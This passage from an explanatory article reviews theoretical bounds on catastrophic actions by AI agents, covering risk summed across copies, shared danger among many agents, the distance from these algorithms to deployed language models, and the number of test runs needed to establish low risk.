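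Designers can add up the copies' separate risks even if they don't know how the failures are related, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum. To keep that chance below 1 per cent for 1,000 copies, they need a bound of 1 in 100,000 for each copy. Achieving such a low bound can require a much longer run. Under the later bound of Plaut and colleagues, ignoring logarithms, reducing catastrophe regret a hundredfold takes a run 100 million times as long, even in one dimension. The safety corollary of Ebtekar and Cohen has no failure probability to add up, although each copy uses its own history to judge what is unprecedented.

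Many agents can also together cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. Suppose a power grid fails if more than half of 1,000 heating systems switch on at six o'clock, and all of them do. The grid would still fail if any one system followed its baseline instead, so each system on its own has zero S-dangerousness. Designers can avoid missing this shared danger by treating all the systems as a single agent, whose baseline is that every system follows its own baseline.

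### The distance from deployed systems

Both of Kosoy's theorems need a finite list of hypotheses, and Plaut and colleagues note that updating the hypotheses' probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions of this kind. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is tractable only with very simple world-models, and the Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable.

Plaut and colleagues come closest to a usable algorithm. Theirs allows infinitely many states, and a computer could run it on a small problem, but they describe it as "not ready for practical usage". They mention that it needs a lot of computation, a perfect measure of distance, and an agent that observes the state of the world completely. A surgical robot sees only part of the patient, and two patients who look alike to it may need different treatment.

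None of these theorems covers the large language models that companies deploy. Each theorem applies to a particular algorithm, and its proof depends on the rule that algorithm uses to decide when to act. Language models do not run these algorithms. A language model might still satisfy some bound, but users cannot rely on that bound until somebody can state it.

Ebtekar and Cohen see a role for both theory and experiment. Only experiments can show whether designers can acceptably balance performance and safety in real tasks. Theory can reveal ways an agent might fail and help predict whether a good experimental result will carry over to new conditions. They also mention that other researchers have trained a form of pessimism into neural networks in a different context.

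Establishing a low risk by experiment alone takes many runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per run, testers need about 3,000 independent runs without a catastrophe. For a chance below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000. They also have to simulate any danger too serious to risk in reality, and their results apply only to conditions like those in the tests.
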